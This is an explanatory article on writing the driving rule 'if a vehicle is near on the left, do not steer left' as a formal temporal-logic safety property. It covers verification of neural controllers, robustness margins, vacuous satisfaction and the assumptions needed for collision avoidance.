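# Writing a driving rule as a formal safety property: "if a vehicle is near on the left, do not steer left"

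## The driving rule and the system it applies to

A formal property is a statement in a logic, with an exact meaning, that is either true or false of a given system. Engineers who build automated cars write such properties because traffic laws and driving manuals use ordinary language, which is too imprecise for a program to check directly. An example of a driving rule is "if a vehicle is within 5 metres on the left, do not steer left". The automated car it governs is called the *ego vehicle*. The rule's *precondition* is that a vehicle is within 5 metres on the left, and its *postcondition* is that the ego vehicle does not steer left.

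The rule is a *safety property*, meaning that any violation shows up in a finite stretch of behaviour. If the ego vehicle steers left while another vehicle is near on its left, a recording that ends at that moment proves the violation. By contrast, no finite recording can prove a violation of "the car eventually reaches its destination", because the car might still arrive later. Calling the rule a safety property does not imply that following it makes anyone safer. The survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives "stay in lane for all times" as a safety specification that a driver preparing for a left turn may properly break. The survey also shows that the 5-metre rule has a common form. It covers work by Esterle and colleagues, who wrote German rules for dual carriageways as "premise implies conclusion", to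 hold at all times, using temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always").

Almost every word of the rule can be read in more than one way. "Vehicle" may or may not include a bicycle, a parked van or a trailer. Five metres could be measured between the centres of the two cars or between the nearest points of their bodies. If two cars 1.8 metres wide are side by side with their centres 5 metres apart, the gap between their bodies is only 3.2 metres. "On the left" could mean left of the ego vehicle's body or left of its lane, and a lorry whose rear bumper is 4 metres ahead and one metre to the left could count as on the left or in front.

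Read literally, "steer left" means δ > 0, where δ is the steering angle, positive to the left. But on a road that bends left, the ego vehicle has to hold δ above zero to stay in its own lane, so the literal rule would forbid it from doing so when a car is alongside in the left lane. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017), which checks a close relative of this rule on a real network, constrains the car's sideways speed instead, requiring that the network never suggest a large velocity to the left when a vehicle is on the left. This version needs a numerical threshold for "large".

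### One control cycle

An automated car repeats the same cycle many times a second, starting with its sensors. On Waymo's robotaxis, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) captures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings, cameras capture the text of signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speeds, even in rain and fog, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The *perception system* turns these data into objects with positions and speeds, such as a car 4.2 metres to the left travelling at 27 metres per second. A planner predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path for the next few seconds. A controller converts the path into a steering angle δ and an acceleration. The car moves, and the sensors measure again. A *trace* is the record over time of the quantities in a formula, here the distance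 to the nearest vehicle on the left and the angle δ.

An engineer can apply the rule at different points in this cycle, and its meaning depends on which one. If the rule refers to the true positions on the road, it covers what matters to the people in both cars. No program on board has those positions, but a simulator does, and so does a test track with accurate enough measuring equipment. If the rule refers to the positions that the perception system reports, software can check it in every cycle, but every error in those positions carries over into the check. If the perception system misses a motorcycle, the software evaluates the precondition as false, and the car complies with this version of the rule while it steers into the rider.

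The remaining option is to apply the rule to a network's raw input, such as the pixels of a camera image. This requires specifying which images show a vehicle within 5 metres on the left. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, point out that even one camera produces an input space with millions of dimensions, and they recommend reasoning about features such as the positions of objects instead.

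### Three designs

In hand-written control code, the rule can be a line that a reviewer can find and read: if the reported distance on the left is 5 metres or less, set any positive δ to zero. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's driver-assistance software relied on hand-written heuristics for highway driving until the end of September 2024, having dropped them for city driving earlier that year. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the explicit, modular approach was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

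A learned controller can also take measured quantities as its input, as does the network that Cheng and colleagues examined in 2017. It reads 84 numbers, which describe the ego vehicle's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the condition of the road. It outputs a probability distribution over possible actions, each made up of a sideways velocity and a forward acceleration, and the safety requirement limits the mean of that distribution. No single line of code implements the rule, because the behaviour is spread over thousands of weights. The precondition, however, concerns quantities among the 84 inputs, so an engineer can write it as inequalities on those inputs. The team had checked beforehand that the training data contained no example of the forbidden move, but when they trained several networks on it, they were surprised to find that only some guaranteed the property.

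The last design maps camera images to a path or directly to steering. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network from Audi that computes the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow. They contrast this "direct perception" with "mediated perception", in which the software first extracts objects and lane markings, then works out where the car may go. Audi's network served as a backup for a mediated perception system. Its input consists only of pixels, so there is no input variable for the distance to the vehicle on the left, which the precondition of the 5-metre rule needs.

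### How current systems divide the work

Commercial systems in 2026 mix these designs, and their makers disagree about how much of each to use. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) says Tesla, Wayve and Waabi favor "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation.

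Waymo's own software is learned too, but a rule could still be applied to its intermediate outputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one part of the model that fuses sensor data into objects, another that generates trajectories for the car, and a separate onboard validation layer that verifies those trajectories. The 5-metre rule could take its distance from the objects and its steering from the trajectory. Waymo calls the validation layer "AI-based" and says that it applies hard physical constraints and traffic laws with the help of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, so the layer is not simply a list of hand-written rules. The company's posts do not list the constraints.

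NVIDIA, which sells computers and software to carmakers, keeps the two kinds of software more separate. Its driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, announced in January 2026, uses an end-to-end network for the core driving and runs a "classical safety stack" in parallel. In June, NVIDIA described surrounding learned driving models with a layer of "deterministic, rule-based functions", such as automatic emergency braking and blind spot monitoring. Blind spot monitoring is the closest feature in ordinary production cars to the 5-metre rule. It has much the same precondition, but it usually warns the driver without intervening in the steering.

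Engineers at Wayve, a London company that licenses its driving system to carmakers, think hand-written safety logic can do harm. In *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, the company's vice president of AI says such logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. The left bend described above is a small example of this. The technology chief of Nissan, one of Wayve's customers, calls the system the "most advanced" but still finds it hard to see how it makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, who works on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, would not call either technology safer.

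These views come mostly from people with something to sell. Axios observes that the standards Waymo urges on the industry would reward Waymo's own head start. The designs may also be more alike than the marketing suggests. Understanding AI reports that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all train their networks end to end, and quotes a Waymo researcher who notes that the phrase describes a way of training, in which error signals flow back through the whole network. A network trained this way can still have distinct parts. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI could find no details about it. For the 5-metre rule, it matters whether the software computes, somewhere, an explicit distance to the vehicle on the left that a check can read, and the label "end-to-end" does little to settle that.

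### What a ReLU network computes

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, made of many small units, or neurons. In the type that matters most for proofs, each neuron is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

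The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next, and the last layer usually outputs a plain weighted sum. Training automatically adjusts the weights w and the constants b until the network's outputs are close to the examples.

A toy network with a single neuron can satisfy the 5-metre rule. Let d be the distance in metres to the vehicle on the left, let the neuron compute h = max(0, d − 5), and let the leftward steering angle in degrees be δ = 2h. When d is at most 5, h and δ are both zero. At 8 metres, δ is 6 degrees. The network would drive badly, because it steers left whenever there is room, but it never breaks the rule. If training had produced a constant of 4.8 instead of 5, the car would violate the rule at a distance of 4.9 metres, where the neuron would give 0.1 and the car would steer left by 0.2 degrees.

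Each ReLU acts as an if-then-else statement: if the sum is positive, it passes the sum on, and otherwise it gives zero. Once the branch is fixed for every neuron, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of branches, which is more than a trillion for a network of only 40 neurons. Cheng and colleagues identify a problem this raises for certifying safety-critical software, where engineers show that their tests have exercised the branches of a program. Meeting that standard is infeasible for a ReLU network because the number of branch combinations grows exponentially. A network whose neurons compute a smooth arctangent curve has no branches, so a single test meets the standard but shows almost nothing.

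### Proof, testing and monitoring

*Testing* means running the system on chosen inputs and checking the results. The faulty toy network passes tests at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, so those tests alone would miss its fault. A *proof* covers every input in a described set. For the toy network it needs two cases. If d is at most 4.8, the neuron gives zero and the rule holds. If d is greater than 4.8, then δ = 2(d − 4.8), which is positive, so the network breaks the rule at distances between 4.8 and 5 metres. A *verifier* is a program that carries out such reasoning on networks of realistic size. It either proves the input-output property or returns a *counterexample*, a concrete input that breaks it, such as d = 4.9. (A concrete trace that breaks a formula is also called a counterexample.) The proof covers only the number d that enters the network, and whether d is the true distance depends on the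 perception system.

Engineers still rely mainly on testing to check the safety of whole vehicles, although a car that passes every test might still fail the next one. Fremont and colleagues judged in 2021 that existing proof methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception, and they searched simulations for failures instead. In one study, they tested the software of a real automated car against a simulated pedestrian who hesitates while crossing the road. Over 1,000 simulated tests produced several dozen safety violations. The team then repeated some of the tests on a track with a real car and a robotic dummy, and got several unsafe runs and one collision. The simulations had therefore pointed to real faults, although the car's path on the track differed significantly from its simulated path.

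*Monitoring* uses a program, called a *monitor*, to check a formula while the car drives. The monitor checks only the current trace, so the size of the network does not matter. For the 5-metre rule, it would check the reported distance and the steering angle in every cycle. If it reads the angle after the controller has sent it, it can only record a breach. Waymo's validation layer instead checks the planned path, so it can act before the car moves if a safer action is available.

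A proof holds only under the conditions it assumes. The *operational design domain* of an automated car is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A proof of the 5-metre rule for a dry motorway does not show that the rule holds on a roundabout in snow. Fremont and colleagues therefore want a monitor that triggers a fallback when the car is about to leave its domain. The fallback is either a manoeuvre that brings the car to a state of minimal risk or a call to a human supervisor. It may have to break a minor rule, for instance by stopping in a no-parking zone, to keep a critical one.

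## Writing the rule as a formula

Before a monitor or a verifier can evaluate the 5-metre rule, an engineer has to write it as a formula. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) divide this work into "codification", which gives a rule its logical form, and "concretization", which gives each of its terms a meaning that a program can compute. The logical form of the 5-metre rule fits on one line, and most of the difficulty is in defining its terms.

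### Building the formula

The formula uses three *signals*, which are quantities that have a value at every moment of a drive. For each vehicle v, d(v) is the shortest distance in metres between its body and the ego vehicle's body. The bearing β(v) is the angle from the ego vehicle's heading to the direction of v, positive to the left. The third signal is the ego vehicle's steering angle δ, in radians.

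A *predicate* is a condition on signals that is true or false at each moment. "Within 5 metres" becomes d(v) ≤ 5, and "do not steer left" becomes δ ≤ 0, which permits steering straight or to the right. "On the left" needs limits on the bearing. A lorry whose rear bumper is 4 metres ahead and one metre to the left has a bearing of about 14 degrees. It counts as in front if left(v) means a bearing between 30 and 150 degrees, but as on the left if the limits are 10 and 170 degrees.

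An *implication*, A → B, connects the precondition to the postcondition. It is false only when A is true and B is false, so it means the same as "not A, or B". With ∧ for "and", the rule for one vehicle at one moment is:

left(v) ∧ d(v) ≤ 5 → δ ≤ 0

A *quantifier*, "for every vehicle v", extends this to all the vehicles around the car, and the operator G ("globally", or "always") extends it to every moment:

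G( for every vehicle v: left(v) ∧ d(v) ≤ 5 → δ ≤ 0 )

Small changes to this line would change the rule it expresses. If the quantifier were "for some vehicle v", one distant car would make the formula true, because the implication holds for that car whatever the value of δ. If the arrow were "and", the formula would require every vehicle to be within 5 metres on the left all the time.

With few exceptions, the driving formulas that Mehdipour and colleagues reviewed do without quantifiers over objects, and this rule can too. The perception system reports a finite list of vehicles, so "for every vehicle" is just a long chain of "and". Since δ is the same whichever vehicle is in question, only the nearest vehicle on the left matters. Let d, without the v, be the distance to that vehicle, or infinity if there is none. The formula then shrinks to:

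G( d ≤ 5 → δ ≤ 0 )

The short version omits which vehicle is near. That doesn't matter for this rule, but it would for a rule about overtaking, where the ego vehicle has to be behind, then beside, then in front of the same vehicle.

Esterle and colleagues' set of German rules contains a formula much like this one. Their rule for a driver being overtaken is that if the ego vehicle is near another vehicle and to its right, the ego vehicle does not accelerate. In their tests, "near" meant within 3 metres, and "accelerate" meant at more than 0.5 metres per second squared.

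### Linear and signal temporal logic

The operator G comes from *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Its other time operators are F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Mehdipour and colleagues give the example G(por → (sd U pos)), which means that at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the vehicle must slow down until she is on the sidewalk. LTL deals only with the order of events, so it cannot express "within two seconds". Its basic statements are either true or false, so another program has to decide beforehand whether d ≤ 5 is true.

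*Signal temporal logic*, or STL, works directly on signals and allows a time interval on each operator. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Mansion and colleagues, 2024) gives the example G[2,3](v > 5), which is true at time T if the speed v stays above 5 from T + 2 to T + 3. Mehdipour and colleagues found that STL was the preferred logic for rules of the road. The basic 5-metre rule does not strictly need STL, because it compares quantities at a single moment. STL is needed for rules with a deadline and for measuring how badly a car has broken the rule.

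### Three rules that sound alike

A driving instructor could say "keep away from that car on your left" and mean any of three things:

- Prohibition: G( d ≤ 5 → δ ≤ 0 )
- Obligation to steer away: G( d ≤ 5 → δ < 0 )
- Response: G( d ≤ 5 → F[0,2] d > 5 )

The first two formulas differ by a single character. A car that drives straight with another car on its left obeys the prohibition but breaks the obligation. With a vehicle on each side, a car can obey both the prohibition and its mirror image for the right only by keeping δ = 0, but it cannot obey both obligations, because they require δ to be both below and above zero.

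The response rule requires that, whenever the gap is 5 metres or less, it exceeds 5 metres at some point in the next two seconds. The ego vehicle could do this by braking, or the other driver could do it by turning off. Because the formula contains no steering condition, the ego vehicle could also steer left for half a second and still satisfy it, provided the gap opens in time. It could also steer away correctly and violate the rule because the other car follows it. The prohibition therefore suits a check on the ego vehicle's controller, while the response rule describes an outcome that depends on both drivers. The response rule also only rules out the gap staying at 5 metres or less for two whole seconds, so a neighbouring car that drifts out to 5.1 metres for an instant every 1.9 seconds never causes a violation.

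Like the prohibition, the obligation to steer away is a safety property because a single recorded moment can prove a violation. The response rule is a safety property only because of its deadline. Two seconds of recording with the gap at 5 metres or less prove a violation. Without the deadline, the formula becomes G(d ≤ 5 → F d > 5), which no finite recording can refute, just as none can refute "the car eventually reaches its destination".

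A deadline also makes the rule practical to monitor, although the verdict may arrive two seconds late. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that programs cannot in general efficiently monitor formulas that depend on an unlimited future. They give a procedure for rewriting formulas with a deadline to refer only to the past. The response rule becomes "at some moment in the last two seconds, the gap was above 5 metres", which a monitor can evaluate from stored data.

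A fourth formula is easy to confuse with the prohibition. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) includes the driving rule G(merge-left ∧ clear-left ∧ lane-to-left → change-left), which means that if the car is trying to merge left, the left is clear and there is a lane there, the car changes lane. The rule requires nothing when the left is not clear, so a car that steers left into a neighbouring vehicle does not violate it, and an engineer who wants the prohibition has to write it separately.

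### The satisfaction margin

A true-or-false verdict is the same for a car that steers slightly left with a vehicle 4.9 metres away and one that swerves left with a vehicle 1 metre away. STL also has a *satisfaction margin* (most papers call it "robustness"), which measures how far a trace is from the boundary between obeying the formula and breaking it. Chalupa and colleagues define it for each part of a formula, much as earlier work did for STL. The margin of an inequality is the difference between its two sides. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two margins, and "always" takes the smallest margin over time.

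For the 5-metre rule, the margin of d ≤ 5 is 5 − d, so the margin of its negation is d − 5. The margin of δ ≤ 0 is −δ. The implication means "not near, or not steering left", so its margin at one moment is max(d − 5, −δ). The margin of the whole formula is the minimum of this value over the trace. The table shows the calculation for a three-sample trace in which the ego vehicle steers left less and less sharply as it approaches another car.

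| d (metres) | δ (radians) | d − 5 | −δ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.05 | 2 | −0.05 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.5 |
| 4.8 | 0.01 | −0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The minimum is −0.01, so the trace violates the rule. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the general theorem that a trace satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. The ego vehicle steered left in all three samples, but in the first two the other car was far enough away. In the third, straightening the wheels by 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) would have been enough to comply.

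The theorem does not cover a margin of exactly zero, which is a problem for this rule. A car driving straight beside its neighbour, with d = 4 and δ = 0, obeys the rule but has a margin of max(−1, 0) = 0. While the other car stays near, only steering right makes the margin positive. Software that steers to maximize the margin would therefore steer right, although the rule only forbids steering left.

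### Metres and radians

The table's column of larger values contains 2 metres, 0.5 metres and −0.01 radians, so taking their minimum mixes metres and radians. Chalupa and colleagues note that such a margin has no direct physical meaning, and that this limitation comes from the standard definition for STL. The margin's sign is still reliable, but its size can be misleading. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot that must be beyond position 5, on a scale of 0 to 10, with more than 30 per cent battery. At position 6, its margin is 1 whether the battery is at 31 per cent or full.

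For the 5-metre rule, the distortion can make a more dangerous violation look milder. Steering angles on a fast road are a few hundredths of a radian, so in almost any violation −δ is larger than d − 5 and alone determines the margin. If one car steers left by 0.05 radians with a vehicle 4.8 metres away, and another steers left by 0.04 radians with a vehicle 1 metre away, their margins are −0.05 and −0.04. The second violation gets the better margin even though the other vehicle is much closer.

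Engineers usually fix this by dividing each signal by a typical range before comparing them. If the engineer divides distances by 5 metres and steering angles by 0.5 radians, the first car's margin becomes max(−0.04, −0.1) = −0.04 and the second's becomes max(−0.8, −0.08) = −0.08. The car at 1 metre now has the more severe violation. The three-sample trace changes from −0.01 to −0.02 and remains a violation, because dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign.

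The ranges are a matter of judgement, and they affect the ranking. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), which uses margins to search for failures, fixes a range for each signal and warns that the trace with the smaller scaled margin may not have the smaller unscaled margin. A search program that follows the margin will therefore explore different situations depending on the ranges. The same problem arose in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022) with a speed of 60 mph and an angle of 1.6 degrees. That paper passed its margins through the tanh function, which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1.

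Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, use a margin without units. Their program generates many paths the ego vehicle could take over the next few moments, combines them with the recorded or predicted movements of other vehicles, and counts how often the predicate keeps its present truth value. It then rescales that frequency to between −1 and 1. Because this is slow, they train a statistical model to estimate the result while the car drives. If two cars are both 5.5 metres from a neighbour, but one is driving parallel to it and the other is closing in, the ordinary margin of d > 5 is 0.5 for both. A margin based on predictions would be lower for the second car, though it is only as good as the predictions.

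### A left-hand bend

A worked example shows how badly the literal rule fails on a left-hand bend. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane of a road that bends left with a radius of 200 metres, and another car is alongside in the left lane, 4 metres away. The ego vehicle's wheelbase, the distance between its front and rear axles, is 2.8 metres. At speeds low enough for the tyres not to slip sideways, the steering angle that follows the bend is

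δ = arctan(2.8 / 200) ≈ 0.014 radians ≈ 0.8 degrees

If the ego vehicle obeys the rule and holds δ at zero instead, it goes straight while the road curves left. Over a distance s it departs from its lane by about s²/(2R), where R is the radius of the bend. After 40 metres that is 1,600/400 = 4 metres, more than the width of a typical motorway lane. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle leaves the lane on the right in two seconds. The margin doesn't solve this problem either, because the car that follows the bend correctly scores max(−1, −0.014) = −0.014, worse than the −0.01 of the car that steered towards its neighbour in the table.

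One repair is a tolerance band, which permits a little left steering. To allow this bend, the band has to reach at least 0.8 degrees, so let the postcondition be δ ≤ 1 degree. But a steering angle of 0.8 degrees bends the car's path to a radius of 200 metres on a straight road as well as on a curved one. On a straight road, the car would move 4 metres to the left in 40 metres and hit the vehicle beside it while still satisfying the postcondition.

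A better band varies with the curve of the road. The software looks up the lane's curvature on a map, computes the steering angle the lane requires, and permits at most 0.1 degrees more. This allows the steering needed on the bend and catches the swerve on the straight. It still lets the car drift half a metre in 40 metres, or 2 metres in 80, and it depends on an accurate map. It also misses a car that already points towards its neighbour but has its wheels straight.

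The alternative is to drop the steering angle and write the postcondition in terms of movement relative to the lane. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, use a model of lane keeping that is suited to this. It describes the car by its sideways offset from the lane centre, its sideways velocity, the angle between its heading and the lane, and its rate of turning. The bend enters the model separately, as the rate at which the road requires the car to turn, which is forward speed divided by radius. Let θ be the angle between the car's direction of travel and the lane, positive to the left. The sideways speed relative to the lane is then u = speed × sin θ, and the rule becomes:

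G( d ≤ 5 → u ≤ 0.1 metres per second )

The threshold is above zero because no car follows its lane perfectly. The table compares the four postconditions for a car travelling at 20 metres per second with another vehicle near on its left.

| Postcondition | Follows the lane round the bend | Steers 0.8° left on a straight road | Wheels straight, but travelling 2° to the left of a straight lane |
|---|---|---|---|
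| δ ≤ 0 | violated | violated | satisfied |
| δ ≤ 1° | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| δ at most 0.1° above the lane's own angle | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| u ≤ 0.1 m/s | satisfied | violated after about 0.05 s | violated |

The last formula is the only one that classifies all three cases correctly, since only the driver in the first column is doing nothing wrong. In the third column, the car approaches its neighbour at 0.7 metres per second and would close a gap of 4 metres in less than six seconds, even without steering left.

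The new postcondition also has a drawback, because a controller can set δ to zero at once but cannot do the same to the car's sideways speed. If another vehicle comes within 5 metres while the ego vehicle is halfway through a lane change, the ego vehicle violates the rule before it can react. The engineer has to allow it about a second to comply, so the rule becomes a requirement to respond within a deadline. The network that Cheng and colleagues examined in 2017 avoids this problem because it outputs a sideways velocity directly, and the rule can apply to that command.

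The threshold also restricts harmless corrections. If a gust pushes the ego vehicle half a metre to the right of its lane centre, the rule makes it take at least five seconds to return. With a threshold of zero, it could not return until the other vehicle had gone, and each further gust would push it closer to the right-hand edge. A more natural rule would be "do not move further left than you were when the other vehicle came near". To express this, the formula must store the car's position at one moment and compare it with later positions, which standard STL cannot do. Reimann and colleagues had the same problem when their formulas needed to refer to a car's starting lane, and they had to supply that lane from outside. The richer logic that Chalupa and colleagues monitor has variables that can store such values.

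### Reference points

So far, the distance d(v) has been the gap between the nearest points of two vehicles, but software often tracks only one point per vehicle. Reimann and colleagues represent each vehicle as a box and track its front-left corner. The sideways distance between two of these corners includes the width of the vehicle on the left, so their formula for danger on the left adds that width to the safe distance. In their coordinates, "within 5 metres on the left" means that the corners are at most 6.8 metres apart if the vehicle on the left is a car 1.8 metres wide, and at most 7.5 metres apart if it is a lorry 2.5 metres wide. If an engineer leaves out the width and writes 5 metres, the rule will not apply to the lorry until the gap is 2.5 metres.

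Reimann and colleagues require both the sideways distance and the distance along the road to be dangerous before the rule forbids steering left. A car in the next lane may be 2 metres to the left but 80 metres ahead, and it should not stop the ego vehicle from steering left. They measure both distances in coordinates that follow the road, as Lin and colleagues do, so that "left" means towards the left side of the road even in a bend. In a left-hand bend of radius 200 metres, a car 80 metres ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane is about 16 metres to the left of a line drawn straight ahead from the ego vehicle.

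The boundaries between regions can also change a rule's meaning. Esterle and colleagues let "left", "right", "in front" and "behind" overlap, so a vehicle can be both on the left and in front. They defined these regions differently in earlier work, and they note that the overlap changed the meaning of one of their rules from overtaking to passing.

### Thresholds and vague legal wording

The 5-metre rule contains a number, but legal texts can leave distances and speeds to judgement. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) observes that people can apply traffic rules reliably, and that the rules therefore depend on how things are arranged on the road rather than on accurate measurements. Virginia's traffic code forbids following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", and *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles*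 (2022) finds the same difficulty with phrases such as "safe distance" and "move slowly" in Chinese law. To write such a rule as a formula, somebody has to replace these phrases with numbers or with calculations that yield them.

Courts sometimes supply the number that a formula needs. German law allows a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. Esterle and colleagues found court rulings that set the minimum difference at 10 kilometres per hour for trucks and, lacking a better figure, used it for cars too. They found no usable value for "dense traffic", so they settled on eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. The German provision closest to the 5-metre rule requires a "sufficient lateral distance" from other road users when overtaking. Esterle and colleagues did not formalise it, reasoning that a motion planner would keep enough space anyway.

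A number that suits one situation may not suit another. Esterle and colleagues set "near" at 3 metres for the rule about being overtaken and at 5 metres for the zipper merge, in which cars from a lane that is ending take turns to join the next one. The merge also shows that the 5-metre rule needs exceptions. Their formula for it describes a car in the ending lane with another vehicle to its left, within 5 metres and not ahead of it. German law expects the vehicle on the left to let that car in. If the car in the ending lane is the ego vehicle, the 5-metre rule forbids it to steer left at exactly that moment, and in heavy traffic it might never get out of its lane. Their method deals with exceptions by adding the negation of each one to the precondition:

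G( d ≤ 5 ∧ not lane-end → u ≤ 0.1 )

This removes all protection during the merge, so the engineer then has to write another rule to cover it, probably with a smaller distance.

### When the rule holds only because nothing happened

An implication is true whenever its precondition is false. If no vehicle comes within 5 metres on the left during a test drive, the car satisfies the 5-metre rule however it steers, and the satisfaction is called *vacuous*. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes a definition in which a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged. In this test drive, the car would still pass if "do not steer left" were replaced with "steer left as hard as possible".

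Vacuous satisfaction can be safe, as when a cautious car never lets another vehicle come within 5 metres. But it can also hide a mistake. If the perception system reports distances in millimetres and the formula uses metres, the precondition is true only when the other vehicle is within 5 millimetres. If one program treats bearings to the left as positive and another treats them as negative, the formula checks the wrong side of the car. In both cases, the test reports would show almost no violations.

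The satisfaction margin can make this problem worse. In the three-sample trace, the two positive values came entirely from the distance to the other car. On a road where no vehicle on the left comes closer than 60 metres, the margin is at least 55, far higher than any car in traffic could achieve by steering well. An engineer who ranks test drives by margin would therefore put the least informative ones at the top.

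Some formulas are true on every possible trace. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to translate requirements from English. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic wrote:

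F[0,30]( speed > 100 → G[0,20] speed > 100 )

If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment and the formula holds. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, then it is above 100 for the 20 seconds after time zero, and the formula also holds. Even a parked car therefore satisfies the formula, which should have used "and" instead of the implication arrow.

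Dokhanchi and colleagues' software catches errors of this kind by analysing the formula alone. The 5-metre rule would pass that analysis because a car can break it, so its vacuity can be detected only from traces. To check a trace, the software tests whether the precondition of each implication never occurs in it. For the 5-metre rule, this means testing whether the trace satisfies G(d > 5). If it does, the software flags the trace as vacuous, and the engineer knows that the test did not exercise the rule.

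Reimann and colleagues met a related problem when they wrote formulas to recognise recordings of dangerous scenarios, such as another car cutting in. Their formulas described how the vehicles behave until danger arises. An "until" formula is trivially true if its second part is true at the outset, so most of their early formulas were true of certain recordings that began with the cars already too close, regardless of how the cars behaved. They added a condition that the situation must be safe for an initial period, which was 0.6 seconds in their experiments.

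How an engineer counts violations matters for the same reason. Esterle and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of human drivers in Germany and China and calculated each violation rate twice, once over the full recording and once over only the time when the precondition was true. Their lane-change rule requires a safe distance to the vehicle behind, and its precondition is true only at the instant a car crosses the lane boundary. Violations were negligible over the full recording, but roughly one in four lane changes broke the rule. To calculate the comparable rate for the 5-metre rule, an engineer would take the time when a vehicle was within 5 metres on the left and find the fraction of it during which the ego vehicle moved towards that vehicle.

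## What must be assumed for the rule to prevent a collision

An automated car can obey the 5-metre rule at every moment and still collide with a vehicle on its left. In its improved form, G( d ≤ 5 → u ≤ 0.1 ), the rule limits only the ego vehicle's own sideways speed u, and only while the gap d is 5 metres or less. Whether this prevents a collision also depends on the other driver, the road surface and the sensors. An engineer who wants to prove that it does needs a longer statement:

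assumptions ∧ G( d ≤ 5 → u ≤ 0.1 ) → G( d > 0 )

If the assumptions hold and the ego vehicle obeys the rule, the gap between the vehicles never reaches zero. The assumptions have to be strong enough to prove this, but the proof is of little use on roads where they often fail.

### Collisions that the rule allows

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and starts to move into the left lane at a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. A car in that lane is 20 metres behind and travelling at 35 metres per second. The gap closes at 15 metres per second, so the car arrives in 1.3 seconds. For the first second the gap is more than 5 metres, so the rule does not apply. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the ego vehicle is 1.8 metres wide and started in the centre of its lane, it had 0.85 metres to move before reaching the lane marking. By the time the precondition becomes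 true, it has crossed the marking and the other car is a third of a second away.

The other driver can also cause the collision. Two such cars driving side by side in the middle of their lanes are 1.7 metres apart. If the driver on the left drifts right at 1 metre per second, the cars touch after 1.7 seconds, even though the ego vehicle has stayed in the middle of its lane.

Even if the neighbouring vehicle drives perfectly, the rule can fail to prevent a collision because it allows a leftward drift of 0.1 metres per second. At that speed, the ego vehicle closes the 1.7-metre gap in 17 seconds without breaking the rule.

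A stricter rule could prevent the first and third collisions, but no rule for the ego vehicle alone can prevent every collision of the second kind. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines an action as "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it. It gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway, which has no such action. A car that always had to avoid that position could not use a motorway with more than two lanes.

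### The assumptions

The table lists what an engineer must assume for the rule to prevent a collision, and what can happen if each assumption is false.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The perception system detects every vehicle near on the left | The ego vehicle steers into a motorcycle that the software has no record of |
| The error in the reported distance has a known limit | A car 4.9 metres away appears to be 5.4 metres away, and the rule does not apply |
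| The delay between measurement and action has a known limit | The software responds to a gap that has since shrunk |
| The tyres grip well enough to stop sideways movement | The car keeps sliding left after the wheels have turned back |
| The steering carries out commands accurately | Wheels that point 0.1 degrees too far left carry the car half a metre left in 40 metres |
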